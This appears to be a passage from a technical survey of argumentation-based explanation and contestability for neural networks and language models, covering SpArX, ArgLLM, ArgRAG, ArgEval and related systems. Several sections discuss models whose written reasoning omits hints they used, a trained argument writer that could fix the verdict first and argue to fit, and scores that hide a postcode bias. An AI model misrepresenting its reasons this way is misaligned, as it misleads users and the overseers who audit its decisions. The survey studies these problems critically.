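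Extending Potyka's mapping to other activation functions, as SpArX does, creates two technical problems. The first is that some neurons can output negative values. A logistic neuron never does, so a positive weight always raises its target's input. A tanh neuron can output −0.5, and with a weight of 2 it then lowers its target's input by 1. SpArX still labels the edge a support because it uses only the sign of the weight. In their toy example, Albini and colleagues label such edges by the sign of weight times activation, which would make this one an attack. Their label is better for explaining what happened in a particular case.

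The second catch concerns ReLU, a common activation function that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. SpArX defines the base score as the activation function applied to the bias, so under ReLU every negative bias gives a base score of 0. Take a neuron with a bias of −1 that receives a total of 2. The neuron outputs 1, but the graph, as Ayoobi and colleagues define it, starts from 0 and arrives at 2. The correspondence is therefore not exact for ReLU networks with negative biases, although they state that it is. Storing the bias itself next to the base score would fix this. The error does not affect their experiments, which compare the original network with the smaller network directly. In those experiments, SpArX matched the original's outputs more closely than LIME did.

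The user chooses how many clusters to keep, and there is no correct number. A graph with few clusters is readable but blends neurons that behave differently, and adding clusters makes it follow the network more closely until it becomes unreadable again. Merging also weakens the link to the network that made the exact graph contestable. If a user changes the base score of an argument that stands for seven neurons, nothing determines which of the seven biases should change, or by how much.

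In deep networks, the errors from merging neurons can build up. SpArX clusters every layer according to the outputs of the original network, even though each merged layer receives slightly distorted signals from the merged layers before it. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, compress one layer at a time and recompute the signals before they cluster the next. On a breast cancer dataset, with a network of 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, this reduced the error in the outputs from 0.0131 to 0.0104, which is about a fifth, not the 26 percent they report. The mismatch between individual neurons and their clusters fell by only 6 percent. So the correction brings the small network's predictions closer to the large one's, but does much less to make the hidden arguments shown in an argument graph resemble the original neurons.

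### Image classifiers and large models

SpArX applies to multilayer perceptrons, but image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the picture. *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) keeps these layers and builds a new classifier on top that is easier to read as an argument graph.

ProtoArgNet builds on a family of classifiers that learn *prototypical parts*, which are characteristic patches such as the beak of a certain kind of bird. These classifiers measure how closely regions of a picture resemble the learned patches, and explain the result by pointing to the matches. ProtoArgNet combines the patches for each class into a "super-prototype" and can also cite differences as reasons against a class. For example, it might classify a picture as a sparrow because of the bird's beak, despite its tail.

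The reasons against come from the last stage of the classifier. ProtoPNet, the best-known system of this family, ends in a simple logistic regression, which is easy to interpret. *Argumentative interpretable image classification*, an earlier workshop paper by the same three authors, replaced that stage with a more accurate multilayer perceptron and relied on the argumentative reading to keep it interpretable. Users can have the graph reduced to the level of detail they want. ProtoArgNet outperformed the leading earlier prototype classifiers on several datasets and gave more compact explanations.

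ProtoArgNet also solves the naming problem better than word clouds do, since people can look at a patch of an image and judge it. But ProtoArgNet is a new architecture, so somebody who already has a trained image classifier must train another model to use it, and loses the main advantage of extraction.

Extracting reasons from large language models is much harder. The largest networks in the SpArX experiments had five hidden layers of 500 neurons each, and Kim and Lee used up to 20 layers of that size. In their 2024 survey, Rago and colleagues found that most work combining argumentation with machine learning used simple models and small datasets, and they identified scale as a bottleneck for explanation.

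Besides being large, language models contain *attention* layers, in which the influence of one word on another depends on the text. Potyka's mapping gives each edge a fixed weight, so it does not apply directly to these layers. One could follow Albini and colleagues and build a new graph for every input, with strengths from an attribution method, but the graph would be only as reliable as that method. Someone would also have to work out what each group of neurons represents before the graph could give reasons that a person would recognise. One shortcut, which is not available for a loan network, is to ask the language model to write the arguments.

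## Making a language model argue both sides and computing its answer

People can agree or disagree with a sentence, which they can't do with a hidden neuron, and language models can write sentences for either side of a question. Freedman and colleagues use this ability in the *argumentative large language model*, or ArgLLM. The model writes and scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD then computes the verdict from them.

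The usual way to get reasons from a language model is *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps and then answers. It generates both the steps and the answer one word fragment at a time, and the answer may not follow from the steps. A reader who finds a mistake in one step can't tell whether the answer depended on it. An ArgLLM, by contrast, calculates its verdict only from the arguments, their scores and the edges between them, so anyone who has the graph can redo the calculation by hand. They can also check whether a mistaken argument mattered by deleting it and scoring the graph again.

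The advantage is even greater when a user wants to correct the system. If the user lowers the score of a bad argument in a graph, one can prove in advance which way the claim's strength will move, if it moves at all. A chatbot that is told it is wrong may change its answer or repeat it, and the user cannot predict which, because the reply is another sample from the same random process.

The method also needs no training and no access to the model's weights, so it works with closed commercial models. It also suits claims that require weighing considerations rather than a chain of deductions. Freedman and colleagues give the example "it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough". An argument for this claim is that milk is a traditional remedy, and an argument against it is that no scientific study has confirmed it.

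These advantages hold whether or not the arguments are the model's own reasons for the verdict, which is a separate dispute.

### The three steps of an ArgLLM

1. *Generate the arguments.* A prompt asks the model for a single short argument supporting the claim, and the same prompt with one word changed asks for an attacking one. The model can answer "N/A" if it finds nothing convincing. At depth 1 the process stops there, with three nodes including the claim. At depth 2 the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of the two arguments, which makes seven.
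2. *Score them.* In a separate prompt, the model states from 0 to 100 percent how confident it is that an argument makes a compelling case for or against its target, taking the argument's truth into account. This number becomes the argument's base score. The claim receives either a neutral 0.5 or a confidence score of its own.
3. *Compute the verdict.* DF-QuAD turns the scored graph into a strength for the claim. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

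At depth 1 with a neutral claim, DF-QuAD gives the claim a score of 0.5 plus half the difference between the supporter's score and the attacker's, so the verdict is "true" exactly when the supporter has the higher score. The explanation is complete but consists of only two sentences and two numbers. At depth 2, an argument can also lose because of an objection to it, as the argument about missed payments did in the loan example.

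Giving the claim its own score changes the picture, because the model's direct opinion then enters the verdict alongside the arguments. Suppose the model is 90 percent confident in the claim before it considers any of them. The attackers' combined strength must then exceed the supporters' by at least 0.44 to bring the claim down to 0.5. In general, for a base score $\tau$ above 0.5, the required lead is

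$$v_a - v_s \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, and the model scores the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking argument at 0.70. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5, its final strength would be 0.575. The reported strength is 0.75, which the formula gives only if the claim started at about 0.71. So most of the increase from 0.5 to 0.75 comes from the model's own score for the claim, and the two arguments add about 0.04. The variants that score the claim were also more accurate, so a designer has to choose between a more accurate verdict and one that rests on the arguments alone.

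The results also depend on how the prompts are worded. Freedman and colleagues wrote three candidate prompts for generating arguments and three for scoring them. With Mixtral, an open model, accuracy on one set of 200 claims ranged from 56 to 77 percent depending on which pair of prompts they used. A user can dispute any argument in the graph, but the graph doesn't show the prompts or that different wording would have produced other arguments and scores.

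Freedman and colleagues do not check the scores against human ratings, because they expect people to disagree widely about how strong a given argument is. Instead, they judge the scores by whether the verdicts are correct. This is reasonable for measuring performance, but it gives users no standard for deciding whether a score of 0.7 is too high.

### What a correction is guaranteed to do

Freedman and colleagues define contestability by two properties of a gradual semantics. Both apply to trees, so every argument is either pro or con.

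Let $Q$ be such a tree with the claim $\alpha^*$, and let $Q'$ be the same tree except that one argument $\beta$ has a higher base score. The semantics satisfies *base score contestability* if, for every such pair,

$$\beta \text{ is pro} \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_{Q'}(\alpha^*) \ge \sigma_{Q}(\alpha^*), \qquad \beta \text{ is con} \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_{Q'}(\alpha^*) \le \sigma_{Q}(\alpha^*).$$

It satisfies *argument relation contestability* if the same two inequalities hold when $Q'$ is $Q$ plus one new argument $\beta$ that attacks or supports exactly one argument in $Q$.

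DF-QuAD has both properties. Raising the base score of $\beta$ cannot lower its strength. On the path from $\beta$ to the claim, each support passes on any change in the same direction, and each attack reverses it. The change therefore reaches the claim in its original direction if the number of attacks is even, and in the opposite direction if it is odd. Adding a new argument has the same effect as raising its base score from 0, so the second property follows from the first.

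The inequalities allow the claim's strength to stay the same, as it does under DF-QuAD when a user adds an attacker alongside one of strength 1. Freedman and colleagues also define strong versions of both properties, with strict inequalities, and state that another gradual semantics, *quadratic energy*, satisfies them whenever the claim's strength is not 1. That exception is too narrow, because a claim with a base score of 0 stays at 0 under quadratic energy while its attackers outweigh its supporters, even if a user strengthens a supporter. The strict guarantee holds if every base score in the graph lies strictly between 0 and 1.

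In the main example, the ArgLLM uses Mixtral to check a claim from StrategyClaim, a dataset of claims that take several steps of reasoning to verify. It wrongly labels the claim false, largely because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user notices a fallacy in the argument and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". In another example, the verdict changes from "false" to "true" after a user adds a supporting argument.

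The user is right in these examples, but the guarantee applies equally to mistaken and self-serving users because it concerns only the direction in which the score moves. A loan applicant could set every argument in their favour to 1. Leofante and colleagues say that contestable AI requires an explanation, grounds for the objection, a way for the two parties to interact, and a way to put the matter right. In their account, the system also assesses the grounds. An ArgLLM accepts whatever number the user enters, so an organisation that deploys one has to decide whose corrections to accept.

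Leofante and colleagues also distinguish between objections to an output, to the reasoning behind it, and to the model as a whole. With an ArgLLM, a user can contest the reasoning behind one output. The correction doesn't carry over to the next claim, because the model writes a new graph for that claim and may repeat the fallacy.

### Arguments from retrieved documents

An ArgLLM draws its arguments from the model's training, so a user who doubts an argument has no source to check. The standard remedy for language models is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant documents and the model reads them before it answers. But the documents may contradict one another, and the user can't see how the model settles the contradiction. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search and replaces the model's judgement with a QBAF.

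The arguments are the claim and the five or ten passages that the search returns, each with a base score of 0.5. The language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. In response to a second prompt, the model identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. The model therefore determines only the edges between arguments and doesn't write or score the arguments themselves.

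Relations between passages run in both directions, so the graph contains cycles, and the system updates the strengths repeatedly until they settle. It uses quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers,

$$E = \sum_{\text{supporters}} \sigma \;-\; \sum_{\text{attackers}} \sigma,$$

and then moves the base score $\tau$ according to

$$\sigma = \tau + (1-\tau)\,h(E) - \tau\,h(-E), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\max(x,0)^2}{1+\max(x,0)^2}.$$

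The claim counts as true if it ends at 0.5 or above.

A user can change a passage's base score or relabel it, for example from attacking to irrelevant. In Zhu and colleagues' example, two passages support a claim, one attacks it, and the system accepts it. After looking at the studies behind the passages, a user lowers one supporting passage's base score to 0.1 and raises the attacking passage's to 0.9. The final strengths are 0.09 and 0.5 for the supporting passages and 0.89 for the attacking one. For the claim, $E = 0.09 + 0.5 - 0.89 = -0.30$ and $h(0.30)$ is about 0.083, so its strength falls to $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.083 = 0.46$ and the system now rejects it.

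The example also shows that, with equal base scores, a careless trial counts as much as a careful one until someone intervenes. If the passages have no relations with each other, the verdict is a majority vote among them, with ties going to "true". Zhu and colleagues tested the system partly on political claims with evidence from Reddit discussions, where the quality of sources surely varies. Links between passages help somewhat, since passages that support each other gain strength, but this strengthens a popular falsehood as much as a well-confirmed fact.

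Freedman and colleagues' guarantees don't carry over directly to ArgRAG, because a passage there can be both pro and con, for instance if it supports the claim and also supports a passage that attacks the claim. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG prompts it for a direct answer, so the user has no argument graph to inspect or contest.

### Arguments from several models

A single model may also miss an important consideration, or write a bad argument and then score it highly. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses several models to write the arguments and a different one to score them. Three small open models each write a separate tree for the claim, with up to three arguments at each node, in any mix of supporting and attacking.

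The system then merges the trees. The simplest option is to keep every argument. Another is to combine arguments from different trees when their similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold. This prevents DF-QuAD from counting repetitions as separate reasons. If three models produce the same argument and each copy has a strength of 0.5, their combined strength is $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, compared with 0.5 for a single copy.

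GPT-4o mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, scores the merged tree. It assesses whether each argument is relevant, factual and unambiguous, then picks one of seven verbal labels from "certain" to "uncertain", which a fixed table converts into numbers. In one example, the three models write nine arguments about a claim about Americans and college. The scorer gives two of them only 0.05, and the claim's final score is 0.837, which gives the correct answer, "true". When asked to reason step by step on its own, GPT-4o mini goes back and forth over the difference between holding a degree and being enrolled, and answers "false".

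The separate scorer removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also makes the answer depend heavily on one model's scores. Even if the three writers fill the tree with good arguments, the scorer can still rate those arguments poorly if its training has left it with a common misconception.

### Corrections that carry over to later cases

In all the systems described so far, a correction affects only one graph, so a hospital using such a system would have to correct the same mistake for each new patient. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call this *local* contestability. They built ArgEval to provide *global* contestability, which means that a correction made for one case can change the underlying mechanism so that it performs better on similar cases.

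ArgEval does most of its processing before it is given any patient's details. The researchers tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four published clinical guidelines. A language model reads the guidelines and compiles a list of treatment options, of which the researchers kept nine. For each option, the model writes a general graph of arguments for and against recommending it. At this stage, the model also scores the arguments and attaches a formal condition to each one, stating which patients the argument applies to.

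For each case, the language model only extracts the patient's details from the description. An ordinary program then checks the conditions, deletes each argument that does not apply along with anything attached to it, and runs DF-QuAD on the rest. The table shows the graph for surgical removal of the tumour, applied to an 85-year-old man whose tumour is in the thalamus, deep in the brain. He scores 90 on the Karnofsky scale, which runs to 100 and measures how well a patient manages everyday life.

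| Argument about surgery | Relation | Base score | Condition | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete removal gives longer survival than partial removal or biopsy | supports | 0.8 | Grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible, Karnofsky score of 70 to 100 | No |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment | supports | 0.8 | Grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible | No |
| Where removal is unsafe, a biopsy should replace it | attacks | 0.88 | Tumour involves a critical brain area, or Karnofsky score of 49 or less | Yes |
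| Trials in elderly patients found no survival advantage over biopsy | attacks | 0.7 | Grade 4 tumour, age 65 or over | Yes |

Both supporting arguments drop out because surgeons cannot safely remove the tumour. The attacking arguments have a combined strength of $1 - 0.12 \times 0.3 = 0.964$, so the recommendation's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.02. A doctor can follow every step and see which facts about the patient removed which arguments.

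These results depend on an earlier correction. In a case study, Dejl and colleagues deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling performance. For one patient, it had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. They made two changes:

- In the graph for the long course of radiotherapy, four supporters outweighed two attackers, which said that a shorter course suits elderly patients better. The researchers raised the attackers' base scores a little and lowered the supporters', until the option fell just below 0.5.
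- The graph for surgery already contained the right objections, but the language model had not realised that they apply to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two patient details to make this clear.

After these changes, 88 percent of the scores for all 360 test patients matched the expert-informed labels, up from 80 percent. This is the clearest evidence so far that a correction prompted by one case can carry over to others. However, this would be harder in a clinic than it was with these test patients. The researchers generated them by combining every value of five features, and tumour location had only three values, so a third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus. The patient whose case they corrected was also one of the 360.

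DF-QuAD also guarantees the direction in which the new base scores move the recommendation, but the new descriptions work through a language model, and nothing guarantees how it will respond to them. Global correction makes a mistake more serious too, since a wrong score now misleads the system about every patient who meets the condition. Dejl and colleagues see a similar problem in their results, which varied a good deal between versions of ArgEval. They suggest that a flaw in a general graph affects every later case.

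### Training a model to argue

The systems described so far use language models without further training. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to score arguments and another to write them, and uses DF-QuAD to work out how each should improve. It also adds a third verdict, "uncertain", because the evidence for a claim is often incomplete or contradictory.

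The graphs are simple. The claim always starts at 0.5, and any number of arguments attack or support it directly. With this fixed starting point, the two cases of the DF-QuAD formula become one:

$$\sigma = 0.5 + 0.5\,(v_s - v_a).$$

The verdict is "true" if $\sigma$ is at least 2/3, "false" if it is at most 1/3, and "uncertain" in between, so one side must lead by at least a third to win. A claim can be "uncertain" because both sides have strong arguments or because neither does. Fact-checkers often distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, but here a reader has to look at the graph to tell which it is.

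The **scoring model** is a language model with a small added network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The researchers first train only the added network to reproduce the scores that the untrained language model gives when prompted. Then they train the whole scorer on claims labelled "true", "uncertain" or "false", with target values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The error is the squared difference between the target and the claim's strength. The individual arguments have no labels. *Back-propagation*, the standard method for training neural networks, passes the error backwards through the DF-QuAD formula to find how each argument's score should change.

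A small case shows how this divides the blame. Suppose a true claim has supporters scored at 0.8 and 0.5 and an attacker scored at 0.6. The supporters combine to 0.9, so the claim reaches $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$, just short of "true". The derivatives of the claim's strength are

$$\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial v'_1} = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25, \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial v'_2} = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.10, \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial v_1} = -0.5.$$

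Training therefore pushes the attacker's score down harder than it pushes the supporters' scores up, whether or not the attacker was a bad argument.

As a result, the scores can stop matching argument quality. Freedman and colleagues took sets of arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality and compared this order with the order of the scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the untrained model's scores reached 0.88. Scorers trained on verdicts alone reached only 0.53 or 0.71, depending on which model had written the training arguments, even though the scorer that reached 0.71 gave the most accurate verdicts on one of the two test sets. Agreement rises above 0.9 with two extra penalties, one for ranking a worse argument above a better one and one for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. Systems that let people correct the scores should probably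 use these penalties, since a user who sees a score of 0.3 needs to be able to trust that the argument is weak.

**The argument writer.** For this model the researchers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs. The model writes several sets of arguments for the same claim, the fixed scorer and DF-QuAD evaluate each set, and training favours the sets with above-average rewards. A set earns 100 if the claim's strength falls in the correct range, and less the further it misses. For a true claim with strength $\sigma$ below 2/3, the reward is

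$$r = 200 \times \frac{\sigma}{2/3} - 100,$$

so a strength of 0.5 earns 50 and a strength of 0 earns −100. Output that the program cannot split into supporting and attacking arguments earns −1,000.

This reward fits poorly with the aim of arguing both sides. For a true claim, the writer gets the highest reward by producing convincing supporting arguments and weak attacking ones, and it gets no extra reward for making the best case against the claim. A writer that became very good at this would in effect decide the verdict first and then write arguments to fit. There is little sign of this yet, if only because training the writer changed the results much less than training the scorer did.

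### Two interfaces

The guarantees are of little use to someone who has to edit a data file to use them. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where people can use an ArgLLM through a chat window. A user types a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030" and sees the tree of arguments, with supports in green and attacks in red. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker, and the claim's strength updates after each change. Users can also type information into the chat, which the system turns into arguments and adds to the tree where they belong, or upload PDF documents for the model to draw on.

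Before starting, the user chooses the scoring rule (DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or Euler-based), a depth of 1 or 2, and up to four supporters and four attackers per argument. The developers limit the depth to avoid overloading people, but the largest setting still allows 73 nodes, far more than most people would read before moving a slider. The website handles only questions with two possible answers.

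*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system without that restriction. Users can ask anything, and the system shows an argument map beside the model's written reply. The map can be a QBAF or one of three other types: a Bayesian map with probabilities, a map of logical formulas joined by named rules of inference, or a map in the style of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates the grounds for a claim from the principle that connects them to it. In automatic mode, the system picks a type to suit the question, or no map, and explains its choice.

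Other language models check each map before the user sees it. At the medium setting, three such judges vote on whether the map is valid, readable and complete, among other things. If a majority doesn't approve, the model that wrote the map revises it using their comments, at most twice. The system shows the last version and the votes, even if that version fails. They can catch a badly built map, but Nowak and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' verdicts with people's.

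In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request this month to review a paper. Two of the three judges reject the first map because its supporting arguments are not connected to the claim. In the repaired map, accepting is rated at 40 percent. The researcher thinks they have more time than the model estimated, and raises the rating of the argument about time from 0.60 to 0.90, which immediately raises the claim to 52 percent. The researcher then submits the change with a note, and the model generates a new map, in which the claim is rated at 63 percent.

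Glassbox resembles ArgLLM-App on the screen but uses its map differently. ArgLLM-App gives the claim's strength as its answer, whereas in Glassbox the language model writes both the map and the reply, and no rule turns the claim's strength into advice. A separate program calculates the strengths for QBAF and Bayesian maps, and the other two types have no strengths. The map is part of the model's input as it continues its reply, so it may well influence the advice, but the model can still advise accepting when the claim is at 40 percent. Nowak and colleagues say that a map shows the model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation.

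Corrections are limited in the same way. When a user submits an edit, the model receives a list of the changes and the recalculated values, with an instruction to either adopt the changes or justify keeping its original map. In the demonstration, only the rise from 40 to 52 percent came from recalculating with the researcher's edit. The further rise to 63 percent came from the model dropping an argument about the researcher's other commitments after reading the note.

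## Whether the arguments shown are the reasons for the output

Researchers call an argument graph faithful in three senses, and a graph can be faithful in one sense and fail in another:

- *It matches the outputs.* The graph gives the same answers as the model it explains.
- *It matches the internal steps.* The intermediate arguments correspond to what happens inside the model on the way to the answer.
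- *It produces the verdict.* A fixed rule computes the answer from the graph.

Suppose a network refuses loans because of applicants' postcodes, and in the data everyone from those postcodes has also missed payments. A graph that shows missed payments as the reason would match every refusal but misdescribe how the network makes its decisions.

A graph extracted from a trained model is faithful if it matches the model's outputs and internal steps. An ArgLLM's graph produces the verdict, so it is faithful in that sense by design. Most of the dispute is about why the language model wrote the arguments in the graph and gave them those scores, which this kind of faithfulness does not explain.

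### How closely an extracted graph follows the network

Potyka's graph of a complete network is the same network in another notation, so it loses nothing. Losses begin when SpArX merges neurons to make the graph readable. Ayoobi and colleagues measure them with two quantities, one for the outputs and one for the hidden neurons:

$$U_{\text{out}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{v}\big(O_x(v) - O'_x(v)\big)^2, \qquad U_{\text{struct}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{C}\sum_{i \in C}\big(o_i(x) - o_C(x)\big)^2.$$

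In the first measure, $O_x(v)$ and $O'_x(v)$ are the values of output neuron $v$ on example $x$ in the original and merged networks. In the second, $o_i(x)$ is the value of an original hidden neuron and $o_C(x)$ is the value of the neuron that replaced its cluster. Both measures are 0 for a perfect match. When explaining a single prediction, examples close to its input get more weight.

The XOR network shows how the two can differ. Neurons 2 and 4 output 2.3 and 1.5 for the pair (1, 0), and a merged neuron that replaces them outputs 1.9. If both neurons have the same weight on their connections to the output, the network's output does not change, because 2.3 + 1.5 equals 2 × 1.9. The structural error is still $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$.

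Ayoobi and colleagues compared SpArX with HAP, a method for pruning networks, as well as with LIME, and found SpArX's explanations more faithful in both comparisons. Only the output measure applies to LIME, because LIME has no hidden neurons. The argument graph has a real advantage here, since it describes the network's internal steps and that description can be tested.

Kim and Lee tried their layer-by-layer compression on networks with 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers of 100, 200 or 500 neurons, and it lowered both measures in every combination. The structural error jumped at particular layers, especially those with many "dead" neurons, which output almost nothing for any input. Some parts of a graph can therefore be much less faithful than others, which a single total doesn't show.

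Kim and Lee measure how hard a graph is to read by multiplying the numbers of merged neurons in each layer. By this measure, a 20-layer network with only two merged neurons per layer has a complexity of $2^{20}$, or over a million. Researchers can measure the faithfulness of such a graph, but it is too complex for anyone to use as an explanation.

### What compression does to the explanation

Users rarely read a whole graph, so the system usually picks out the arguments that mattered most. It does this using an *argument attribution*, a number for how much one argument contributed to the strength of another. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues tested whether merging preserves these numbers in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*. Their attributions measure how sensitive the output's strength is to each argument's base score. They also scored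 each edge (an attack or support) with Shapley values, which average the edge's effect over different combinations of the other edges.

Each merged neuron's score was compared with the average score of the original neurons in its cluster. The table shows how much of the original top ten remained in the top ten after merging.

| Dataset | Arguments kept, 20% compression | Arguments kept, 80% compression | Edges kept, 20% compression | Edges kept, 80% compression |
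|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Breast cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

The compressed graph keeps most of the important arguments but loses most of the important edges. This is a problem for extraction, because the edges are what a graph adds to a flat list of features. A user could reasonably rely on the compressed graph to show which hidden arguments matter, but much less to show which attack or support led to the output.

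The size of the edge result is uncertain, though. Shapley values are slow to compute, so Peacock and colleagues approximated them and tested edges on networks with at most 10 neurons per layer, compared with up to 100 for the arguments. Some of the disagreement may be noise from the approximation. The rising figures for edges also don't show that heavier compression is more faithful, because a smaller graph has fewer edges from which to pick the top ten.

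Their other measures conflict. At every level of compression, the average edge moved by about 30 percent of the ranking's length, close to the 33 percent expected from two random orderings. Yet the correlation between the two sets of edge scores was between 0.70 and 0.89, which is far from random. Peacock and colleagues notice this conflict and conclude that compression preserves the overall pattern but not individual scores.

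They also tested whether a correction to the small graph carries over to the network. They worked out how to change the small graph's edge weights to reach a desired output, then divided each new weight equally among the original connections behind that edge. This produced the desired output in only 2 to 21 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the level of compression, but moved the output in the right direction in 80 to 99.5 percent. Someone who contests a decision through a compressed graph can therefore usually push the network the right way, but will seldom get the result the small graph predicts.

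### Faithful by construction

An ArgLLM computes its verdict from its graph alone, so the case for treating the arguments in that graph as the reasons for the verdict does not depend on approximation. Freedman and colleagues call this "procedural faithfulness" in their later work on inference-time argumentation, which uses trained models.

A reader needs the whole graph, including the claim's own base score, to repeat the calculation. Freedman and colleagues' published figure of the Kepler example omits that score, so a reader who assumes a neutral starting point cannot reproduce the result. The explanation is faithful only if it also shows the model's initial confidence in the claim.

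A more serious objection is that, before the calculation starts, a language model writes the arguments and chooses their scores, and nobody can see why it chose them. Suppose an ArgLLM assesses two loan applicants with the same income and the same missed payments, who differ only in their postcodes. For the first, it scores the income at 0.6 and the missed payments at 0.4, so the claim "this applicant will repay" gets 0.6 and the lender approves the loan. For the second, it swaps the scores, the claim gets 0.4, and the lender refuses. DF-QuAD calculated both results correctly, but the postcode decided the outcome and appears in neither graph.

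The model can also change the result by writing more arguments for one side. With every score fixed at 0.5, three supporters combine to 0.875 against a single attacker's 0.5, which gives the claim a score of 0.69, enough for a verdict of "true" under inference-time argumentation. The model is prompted to write as many convincing arguments as it can find, so a one-sided list could reflect the evidence or the model's prior opinion.

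Designers influence the scores too. In *ARGORA* (2026), another system that computes answers from arguments, a language model rates each argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the system averages the three ratings. The instructions tell the model to treat 0.5 as the score of an adequate argument and to expect most scores to fall between 0.30 and 0.70. A score of 0.65 therefore means something different in ARGORA than in an ArgLLM, whose prompt presents the score as the likelihood that the argument is valid.

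Defenders reply that every score is visible and that users can change any of them. This does help with correction, since the second applicant can object that missed payments do not deserve 0.6, and the claim's strength will rise if the lender agrees. But the applicant would be objecting to a debatable score without knowing that the postcode was behind it. The bias shows only when somebody compares the two graphs and sees different scores for the same arguments, so visible scores are more useful to an auditor with many cases than to an applicant who sees only their own.

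One experiment suggests that an untrained model's scores do not carry much of the answer it would give directly. Freedman and colleagues replaced all the scores from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 0.5. Accuracy on their balanced set of claims fell only from 58.5 to 55.5 percent, while the same model got 63.5 percent when it answered directly. If the scores had reflected the model's direct answer, one would expect accuracy to be closer to 63.5 percent with them and to drop more without them. This evidence is indirect because the model still chose the number of arguments on each side.

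Designers can also limit what the language model decides. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a judge, modelled on the ArgLLM, that compares two options attribute by attribute. The language model only rates how decisive each difference is, from 0 to 1. The data determine which option the difference favours, and the program adds up the signed scores. The model can still rate a difference too highly, but it cannot count a lower price as a disadvantage.

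### Whether the scores are consistent

If a score measures the quality of an argument, paraphrases of that argument should get about the same score. Freedman and colleagues tested this on 150 sets of paraphrases by computing the variance of the scores within each set and averaging the variances. The table shows this average for each scorer, along with the scorer's agreement with the quality ranking. The penalties are for misranking arguments and for scoring paraphrases differently.

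| How the scores arise | Variance across paraphrases | Agreement with quality ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the untrained model | 0.013 | 0.88 |
| Trained on verdicts, Qwen arguments | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| Trained on verdicts, GPT-5 arguments | 0.008 | 0.71 |
| Trained with both penalties, Qwen arguments | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| Trained with both penalties, GPT-5 arguments | 0.006 | 0.92 |

A variance of 0.013 means a typical deviation of about 0.11, and a variance of 0.005 means about 0.07. With one argument on each side and a neutral claim, changing one argument's score by 0.11 moves the claim's score by about 0.06. Rewording an argument could therefore reverse a close verdict even though the reasons stay the same. The best trained scorer makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

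Low variance does not show that a score reflects the quality of the argument, since a scorer that gave every argument 0.5 would have a variance of 0. The scorers trained only on verdicts gave steadier scores than the prompted ones, but their scores followed argument quality less well. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the synthetic data may be partly responsible, but training on verdicts also lowers the scores of good arguments on the wrong side. This is the problem the objection describes, arising here without any intention to mislead.

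The quality ranking comes from language models. GPT-5 wrote the arguments in order of quality, and for both the training and test sets Freedman and colleagues kept only those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice put back in the same order. Agreement of 0.94 therefore shows that the scorer ranks arguments much as these models do. Freedman and colleagues have not yet compared its scores with human judgements.

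### Written reasoning leaves things out

Freedman and colleagues give the weaknesses of chain-of-thought as a reason for their systems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and found that models that used a hint often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Freedman and colleagues also cite later work on these limits, including Cornish and Rogers's 2025 study of DeepSeek's R1 model. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that its written steps produce those answers.

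The same hint can change the answer in a chain of thought without changing the written steps, but it can change an ArgLLM's answer only by changing the graph, because the rule that computes the answer has no other input. The model might write a different argument, omit one, or raise a score. The hint itself would still not appear in the graph, so a reader who sees only that graph is no better informed than a reader of the chain of thought. However, an investigator who runs the system with and without the hint can see exactly which parts of the graph it changed.

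Glassbox lacks this advantage. As Nowak and colleagues acknowledge, its maps show only the model's stated reasoning, so a hint could change the reply without changing the map. Putting the reasoning into a graph makes it easier to read and check, but doesn't by itself make it more faithful than prose.

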